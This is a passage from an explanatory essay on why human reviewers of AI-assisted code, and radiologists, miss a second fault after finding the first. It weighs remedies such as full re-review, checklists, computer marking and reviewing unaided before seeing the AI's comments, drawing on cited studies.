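Data without random assignment are even harder to interpret. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI reviewer at the appliance maker Beko. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. After its introduction, the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although the trend varied between projects. The later changes may have differed from the earlier ones in size or difficulty, so the tool may not have caused the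 increase. Developers usually acted on the comments, as Tufano's reviewers did, but the resolution rate doesn't show whether they missed other faults.

### Remedies

Missing a second fault does the least damage when the overseer only has to accept or reject the work, because one serious fault is enough to reject it. But the second fault can still get through later if the overseer checks only the correction when the work is resubmitted. One remedy is to review the whole corrected version again.

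The letter searches give this remedy some support. People found the second target more often if the first disappeared once found. In another experiment, the display came back later without the first target, and people then found the remaining one as often as if it had been alone from the start. Adamo and colleagues link this to memory, since people no longer have to keep track of the first target. Fixing a known fault before reading the code again would similarly remove it from view, but none of these experiments used code. A second full review would also take far longer than a second look at a screen of letters.

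Checklists have a weaker record. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum found no satisfaction-of-search effect among radiologists who used one. But their overall accuracy was 0.68, much lower than the 0.75 in an earlier study in which radiologists described their search aloud (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Both studies used the same X-rays, but they were separate experiments. Berbaum advised against the checklist and suggested that talking aloud may fit better with the way each radiologist already searches. Radiologists using the checklist also had to turn away from the image to consult it. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues removed that problem by having readers go through the checklist aloud, but the satisfaction-of-search effect persisted.

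A structured procedure can still help in other settings, as it did in Khanna's experiment with a game-playing AI. That procedure controlled where people looked, whereas people can tick off checklist items from memory.

Marking more suspicious places hasn't reliably solved the problem either. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007) describes a test of whether idealised computer marks would help 16 people reading 57 chest X-rays, with and without an added nodule. According to Adamo and colleagues, the marks made no difference to satisfaction of search, but they also cite a study that may conflict with this. Contrast dye, which makes some abnormalities stand out, increased these misses, perhaps because it drew attention away from the rest of the image.

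Showing several different failures is more promising in theory. If each failure reminds reviewers of its own kind of bug, as the comment about null did, then showing them a null value, a wrong total and a missing permission check should lead them to look for three kinds of bug. But reviewers might take the three as a complete list. No trial described here compared how many other faults people found after seeing varied failures with how many they found after seeing similar ones.

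The most common advice is to review the work unaided first. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image before concentrating on the main finding. Neither recommendation comes from a trial that tested it. The nearest evidence is Buçinca's experiment, in which measures such as delaying the AI's explanation made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

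Tools could build such habits into the review. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) designed prototypes to counter confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and fatigue from making many decisions. Reviewers responded well to several of the techniques. The study tested usability and collected opinions, so it can't show whether the tools would help people find more faults.

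Reviewing unaided and then checking the AI's comments needn't take longer than starting with those comments. In Tufano's study, reviewers took 42 minutes on average unaided and 56 when they started from GPT-4's review. A reviewer who works alone first would therefore have about 14 minutes to check the AI's comments before the total passed 56. If the AI finds issues independently of the reviewer, the two together would find about 71% of the planted issues instead of 50%, but checking its comments would add nothing if it finds only what the reviewer has already found.
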